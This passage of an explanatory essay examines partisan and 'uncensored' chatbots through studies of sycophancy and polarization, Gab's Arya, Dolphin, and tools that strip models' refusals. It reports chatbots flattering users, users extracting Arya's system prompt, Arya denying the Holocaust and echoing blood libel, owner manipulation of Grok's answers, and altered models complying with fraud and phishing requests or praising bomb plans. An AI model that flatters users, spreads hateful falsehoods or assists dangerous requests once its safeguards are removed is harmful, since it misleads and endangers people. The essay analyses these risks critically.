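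Conlon and Schwardmann's own results are more reassuring. Their 1,500 participants made decisions in 30 kinds of task, including investing, sharing money with a stranger and supporting public policies. Each participant first said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot before deciding. The chatbot flattered participants and gave 63 percent more arguments for their initial leaning than against it. Even so, among people who leaned in opposite directions, those who talked to the chatbot ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who decided without AI. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82 percent expected the opposite.

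Conlon and Schwardmann think the useful information in the advice outweighed the flattery. When they told the chatbot to be more sycophantic, the moderating effect shrank, but the chatbot still didn't polarize people. Participants also found it less useful and enjoyable. Most of these tasks had little to do with party politics, where people are more invested in being right.

The content of the answers seems to matter more than their tone. Rathje and colleagues traced the rise in extremity to one-sided facts, while validation only made the conversation more enjoyable. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* reports an experiment on ranked-choice voting in which slanted information strongly affected people's attitudes and flattery had a smaller effect. This is a problem for partisan models, because training a model on one side's magazines selects which facts and arguments it will use.

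Jillian Fisher of the University of Washington and colleagues tested partisan bots by telling ChatGPT to respond as a radical Democrat or a radical Republican. Participants divided a city budget, discussed it with the bot and divided it again. In PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI can alter your political*, Fisher said that people moved toward the bot's bias "regardless of initial partisanship." GeekWire's *AI chatbots sway political opinions but education could offer protection* adds that Republicans didn't move significantly further right, probably because of a ceiling effect. So the bots moved people toward the opposing side, but the evidence that they push people further toward their own side is weaker. The researchers also assigned the bots, and people who choose a partisan bot may react differently.

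In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent*, the information scientists He, Horne and Nevo (2026) built a left-wing and a right-wing fact-checker from GPT-5.1. Each had its own instructions and news sources, such as The Guardian for the left-wing bot and Breitbart for the right-wing one. In one experiment, 412 people used both bots, and in another, 293 people chose between them. The bots lowered people's trust in false headlines, whether or not people saw the bot as politically close to them.

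These bots were more reliable than many partisan chatbots would be, because they were also instructed to cite established fact-checkers where possible. People also believed the bots when they were wrong. A partisan bot can apparently correct its own side when it gets the facts right, but will mislead people just as easily when it gets them wrong.

The effects may also fade. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, had 1,983 Americans talk to a bot that posed as a member of one party and either agreed or disagreed with them about an issue. People who talked to an agreeable bot from the other party ended up with a smaller gap between their warmth toward the two parties than people who talked to an agreeable bot from their own. The difference was about 11 percent of the average gap beforehand. In a follow-up at least four weeks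 later, it had disappeared, along with all but one of the other effects. Everyone talked to one of these bots, so the comparisons between groups don't show whether agreeable bots from people's own party made anyone more hostile.

These experiments exposed people to the models only briefly, so they don't rule out the fear. None followed people who chose a partisan chatbot and then used it for months. Short-term research on YouTube has also found little support for similar fears. In *Short-Term Exposure to Filter-Bubble Recommendation Systems Has Limited Polarization Effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed just under 9,000 people more partisan video recommendations and detected no polarizing effect. But a chatbot answers the user's own question and can respond to objections, so it may be more persuasive than a recommended video.

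The model in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) suggests a different group is most at risk. Its AI adviser knows more than the user and aims both to be accurate and to make the user feel well off, so it tilts its advice toward what the user would like to believe. Users who expect this can correct for the tilt, but they still learn less because the advice depends less on the facts. Users who don't expect it mistake flattery for information and may become more radical. The distortion matters most when what people want to be true differs from what they believe. Someone who hopes that tax cuts pay for themselves but suspects they don't is more at risk than someone already convinced. This is a mathematical argument, not a finding about real users, and it applies better to a chatbot that tries to please its users than to one with a fixed party line.

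### Is DepolarizingGPT neutral?

DepolarizingGPT, which integrates both sides, is a possible alternative to partisan models. Rozado and McIntosh say that its answers try to "transcend centrism" and reach a "higher ground" beyond left and right. The Hoover Institution instead describes it as a model built to give centrist answers, which fits its scores near the center.

That higher ground is a political philosophy. McIntosh's institute divides Americans into progressive, modernist and traditional worldviews, looks for "win-win-win" policies that combine the values of all three, and regards this as progress through cultural evolution. DepolarizingGPT was trained on the institute's writings and McIntosh's book, much as RightWingGPT was trained on *National Review*. The philosophy itself takes sides. It assumes that a good answer on abortion will draw on everyone's values, but a person who thinks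 abortion kills a child may not see a compromise as higher ground. DepolarizingGPT is better described as expressing a third, fairly gentle ideology, which political tests can't detect because they have no axis for it.

By Rozado's own standard, the website does better than the model, because a visitor who asks about immigration can compare a left-wing case with a right-wing one. But the site labels only the third answer depolarizing, which hints that it is wiser than the other two. Libertarians and socialists get no answer of their own, and the only viewpoint the site includes beyond left and right is McIntosh's.

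## What has been built since, and what is it used for?

Gab built its chatbots for people to use, whereas Rozado made his partisan models for research. Gab is therefore the clearest case of a group making AI for itself, as Hartford hoped groups would.

### Gab's Christian AI

In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, Torba urged fellow Christians to enter the "AI arms race." Gab had tried several AI systems, he wrote, and "every single one is skewed with a liberal/globalist/talmudic/satanic worldview." (The Talmud is a central text of Judaism, and antisemites use "talmudic" as an insult.) He proposed an AI with no hate speech filters that "doesn't obfuscate and distort historical and Biblical Truth." Thalen reported in *'Based AI'* that Torba saw the race as a spiritual battle and thought that losing it to Silicon Valley would mean the suppression of God's word.

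A year later Gab released a set of chatbots. The Counter Extremism Project's *Extremist Content Online* counted 81 fictional and historical characters, including Adolf Hitler. Some spread disinformation, such as the claim that the political left stormed the US Capitol on January 6, 2021.

Users got Gab's default bot, Arya, to print what looked like its system prompt. A copy posted by a forum user named mozz describes Arya as "uncensored" and "unbiased." Another passage that users quoted reads, "You are against vaccines." Chatbots sometimes invent a prompt when asked for one, so these copies don't prove what Gab wrote. If they are genuine, Gab told Arya to be unbiased and also to oppose vaccines.

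Torba uses the word "uncensored" just as loosely. On his podcast, he calls Gab's own model "uncensored, of course," while the blurb for another episode recommends AI as a tool for "promoting our values and beliefs." In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, praised Hitler in public replies on X. Torba told Gab's users that this was a "brief glimpse of an uncensored Grok," and boasted that only Arya consistently landed in the right-wing part of the political compass. He seems to think that an uncensored model will end up expressing his views. Ko's edited Qwen suggests otherwise, since it refused nothing and still favored Beijing's position on Taiwan.

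On July 12, four days after Grok's outburst, Gab let anyone on X tag Arya in a post and get a reply. Within a few weeks, users had tagged it in more than 92,000 posts and received over 56,000 replies, according to Blue Square Alliance Against Hate's *Gab AI*. The group, which campaigns against antisemitism, says its tracking system for antisemitism, Jewish culture and Israel picked up about one in four of the bot's posts. The system tracks topics, so this doesn't mean that a quarter of the posts were hateful. But Arya did question the Holocaust's death toll and describe Hamas's October 7, 2023 attack on Israel as a false flag. The Combat Antisemitism Movement reports in an analysis published by The Jerusalem Post that Arya also endorsed the medieval lie that Jews murder Christian children.

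The bot's audience was small next to that of Grok, which users had tagged in more than 44 million posts since March. It is unclear how Gab produced these answers. The Combat Antisemitism Movement says Gab trained the model to deny the Holocaust. Blue Square Alliance says Gab trained it on posts from its own site, but also that no public information about the training exists. A system prompt alone might have been enough to produce the answers.

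### Where do values end and facts begin?

Hartford claims that there is no single correct alignment because people disagree about what is right. A Christian who opposes abortion and a feminist who defends it disagree in this way, but they can agree on how many abortions took place last year. Hartford's claim doesn't justify a model that disputes how many Jews the Nazis murdered, because that number is the same for every group.

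Vaccines are less clear-cut. Someone "against vaccines" may think that the state shouldn't force parents to vaccinate their children, which is a value, or that vaccines cause autism, which is false. The instruction users quoted is so short that the model has to supply the reasons, and many common arguments against vaccines are false.

Religious models raise a harder problem, because religions make claims about history. Christians generally believe that Jesus died on the cross and rose again, while most Muslims believe that he wasn't crucified. If models could state only what historians accept, neither group's model could affirm its own religion. A better rule would depend on whether a claim is supposed to rest on faith or on historical evidence. A Christian model can affirm the resurrection as an article of faith without misleading anyone about the evidence. Holocaust deniers, however, present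 their claims as ordinary history, and those claims are false. They also accuse real people of inventing a genocide.

Arya was answering in public threads, where some readers had never chosen it, so Hartford's argument that people may run whatever they like on their own computers doesn't cover that use.

The people who control a general-purpose chatbot can blur the same line. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* recounts how Grok, asked in July 2025 for the biggest threat to Western civilization, named misinformation and disinformation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it, and the next day a new version named low birth rates. That question has no correct answer, so Musk was replacing one opinion with another. But an earlier change affected a mostly factual question, whether Musk has spread misinformation. In February 2025, according to PolitiFact,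 X users discovered that someone had manipulated Grok's answers about who spreads misinformation so that it wouldn't name him.

A model's owner can hide a fact they dislike by making the model refuse to discuss it. In the autumn of 2026, the US government's America.gov chatbot cited official records confirming that Joe Biden won the 2020 election, which President Trump disputes. *Trump 'Super Intelligent' AI Tool Stated Biden Won the 2020 Election* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports that the bot later became unavailable and stopped answering some political questions. The outage may have had nothing to do with that answer, but anyone who worries about uncensored models giving false answers should also worry about true answers being removed.

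### Partisan chatbots are uneven

In 2025 Brookings gave seven chatbots two political quizzes, asking each question three times in a fresh conversation. Arya was the most conservative of the seven. It rated the Republicans 70 out of 100 and the Democrats 20, while nearly every other bot gave both parties 50 or declined to rate them.

Gab's Arya leans right, but it doesn't reliably hold a position. Its answers changed between attempts on 42.5 percent of the questions. Some of these changes may have been small, such as from "agree" to "strongly agree," but Arya occasionally gave three different answers to the same question. It also garbled replies, writing "agreeStrongly" or "ly agreeStrong."

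Truth Search, the chatbot of Trump's social network Truth Social, leaned left and came out as "outsider left" on one quiz. It runs on Perplexity, an AI search engine, and Truth Social seems to have changed little except the list of sources. Truth Search cited the same handful of conservative outlets in every answer, often irrelevantly. Asked about public funding for broadcasters, it cited one article on the subject and others on the Chinese Communist Party and Trump's visit to the United Nations. Rozado trained RightWingGPT on conservative magazines, and it moved right, so citing one side's publications evidently shifts a chatbot's politics much less than training on them.

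These were the fixed-answer quizzes that Röttger and colleagues criticize. Their scores should be read with caution, because Grok had moved clearly to the right on one quiz while the other classed it as an "establishment liberal."

Gab isn't the only builder of Christian chatbots. When a blogger named Boucher asked one called BibleGPT about a post by Torba, it replied with verses about judging people by their actions and advised evaluating Torba's words and deeds in light of the Bible. Gab's Arya seems unlikely to give that answer, though it is also supposed to be Christian.

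Open weights let a group build a model that speaks for it, but they also let people who despise the group build one that pretends to speak for it. The Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET, 2023) describes chatbots that users of the message board 4chan made with Meta's open-weight LLaMA model and the website Character.AI. One, "Antifa Patty", is a far-right caricature of a young LGBTQ liberal, a vegan obsessed with TikTok who labels most things racist or capitalist. Another is a racist stereotype of a Black woman.

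### Dolphin and Venice.ai

Most uncensored models don't belong to any group. 10a Labs searched GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and found 1,643 applications that use or recommend an uncensored model. Hartford's Dolphin family is the most widely used, powering 499 of them, or 30 percent.

Hartford promotes Dolphin as a model whose owner decides the alignment, but 10a Labs attributes Dolphin's lead mainly to convenience. Ollama, a popular program for running models at home, includes Dolphin in its library, so a developer can add it with a single command. Of the 1,643 applications, 43 percent mention Ollama in their documentation and 14 percent mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. A developer may therefore pick Dolphin because it is in Ollama's library, without any interest in composable alignment.

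Venice.ai, which sells access to 144 AI models, commissioned its own version of Dolphin from Hartford. He built it on a Mistral model, and it reportedly refuses 2.2 percent of requests. Venice also sells mainstream models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its uncensored models start at 20 cents per million input tokens. Its uncensored products include a general chatbot, a more expensive one for role-play, and erotic image generators. 10a Labs doesn't mention any made for a political party or a religion.

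Few companies sell access to uncensored models. In October 2025 Sokhansanj found only one among the 529 models on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for AI models. Most people who want an uncensored model download it. Sokhansanj counted 43 million downloads across 8,608 uncensored versions on Hugging Face, only slightly more than the 38 million for a single ordinary Qwen model. One person may download a model many times, so neither number is a count of users.

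### What developers build with them

General-purpose chatbots make up 37 percent of the applications in the 10a Labs study. Cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs account for 16 percent each. Erotic role-play and storytelling, one of the uses Hartford defends, accounts for 92 applications, or about 6 percent.

10a Labs classed 411 applications, or 25 percent, as explicitly malicious and the other 75 percent as ambiguous, meaning they could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. The malicious class covers hacking, fraud and malware, but also "content that specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails," which, read broadly, could include a lot of legal erotica. Because 10a Labs put every application in one of these two classes, even a harmless program that sorts someone's documents would be "ambiguous" at best. The 75 percent figure is therefore not evidence of whether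 those applications are mostly harmful or mostly harmless.

As with the study's model counts, no person checked the AI's sorting. The study also covered only public code. Criminals have good reason not to publish theirs, and private users seldom bother to. The study counted an application the same whether thousands of people used it or only its author did. The 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark), an average of seven each, so most probably have very few users.

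### How strong is the misuse objection?

Altered models comply with dangerous requests far more often than the originals do. Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe prompts, on topics such as election disinformation and fraud, to 20 altered models and five originals. On average, the originals complied with 19.2 percent and the altered models with 80.0 percent. A September 2025 preprint gave 18.8 and 74.1 percent, but it used a different AI judge, which later matched 89 percent of Sokhansanj's own labels for whether a model had complied. GPT-5, the judge for the published version, matched 99.7 percent, so the published figures are more reliable.

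Bigger models weren't consistently more compliant, and some that fit on a good home computer complied as often as models several times their size. But compliance only shows that a model will attempt a request. Sokhansanj counted vague answers as partial compliance and didn't test whether a fraudster would get further with the model's help than with a search engine.

The evidence of misuse is mostly anecdotal, because nobody can see what people ask a model on their own laptop. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report, describes a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an uncensored AI to research the explosives needed to destroy Trump Tower. On a cybercrime forum, someone who wanted AI to make scam calls was advised to use software that removes a model's refusals. Samuel Hunter, a counterterrorism researcher, worries most that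 models will encourage people to carry out their plans. He describes altered models that respond to a plan to build a bomb by calling it a great idea, and imagines how that would affect someone with no other company.

Hunter also thinks the police could use such a model to simulate terrorist attacks. Noam Schwartz, who runs an AI security company, mentions catching criminals and researching cybersecurity. These are real uses, and a model that refuses to discuss attacks is little help to someone defending against them. But they are specialist uses, and a police force or security company could get an unrestricted model under contract without anyone releasing it publicly.

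The developer of one refusal-removing program told NPR in reply that AI is like a search engine, a tool that criminals will use along with everyone else, and that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will "lock in power structures forever." The search engine comparison gets weaker as models improve, because a search engine can't write working attack code and, according to NPR, the leading closed models are starting to. Open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones, according to the International AI Safety Report, which NPR cites. His point about power is better, but it supports wide access to capable models, not to models that help plan bombings, which a small business doesn't need in order to compete with a large one.

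### Why deleting a model does little

If Hugging Face deletes an uncensored model, the compressed copies that other users have posted stay up, some on other sites. 10a Labs counted 8,164 such copies on Hugging Face alone. Other people had made about 1,800 copies of one maker's 192 models, and 73 of the Venice edition of Dolphin.

Three accounts had made 52 percent of the copies, so a host would slow the spread more by acting against those three than by pursuing over a thousand makers. But other users could take over the copying, since much of it is automated. Making the models has also become easier. After a program that automates the alteration came out in late 2025, new uncensored models rose from about 89 a month to about 338.

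Developers have better options before they release a model. NPR mentions early research in which omitting material on biological weapons from the training text made models less likely to give dangerous answers. Removing a model's refusals can't give it knowledge it never had. The drawback is that some of the same knowledge is useful in medicine and research.

### Fewer refusals or a group's values?

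The 10a Labs study seems to show demand for fewer refusals, with little sign of demand for group values. Its categories are all kinds of task, and a Baptist and an atheist might both want a chatbot, a security tool or an erotic story. But both 10a Labs and Sokhansanj searched mainly for words such as "uncensored," so they would probably have missed a Catholic model that still declines to help with crimes.

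Sokhansanj's test gives better evidence about what people who alter models want. Altered models helped much more often with harmful instructions such as phishing, where compliance rose from about zero to more than 75 percent. Compliance rose least for requests for biased or stereotyped content. Sokhansanj suggests that the people altering the models may not make bias a priority. If most of them wanted what Torba wants, compliance with those requests should have risen more.

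Some of the demand may be political in another way. One maker's models, most of them built on Chinese originals, are used in only 109 of the applications but have more than a third of all the stars. 10a Labs says they are especially popular in Chinese-language uncensored chat applications. Users there may be looking for information about Tiananmen or for erotica.

Groups may also not need to publish their own model. A congregation can download Dolphin and type a paragraph about its beliefs into the system prompt, and neither study would count this.
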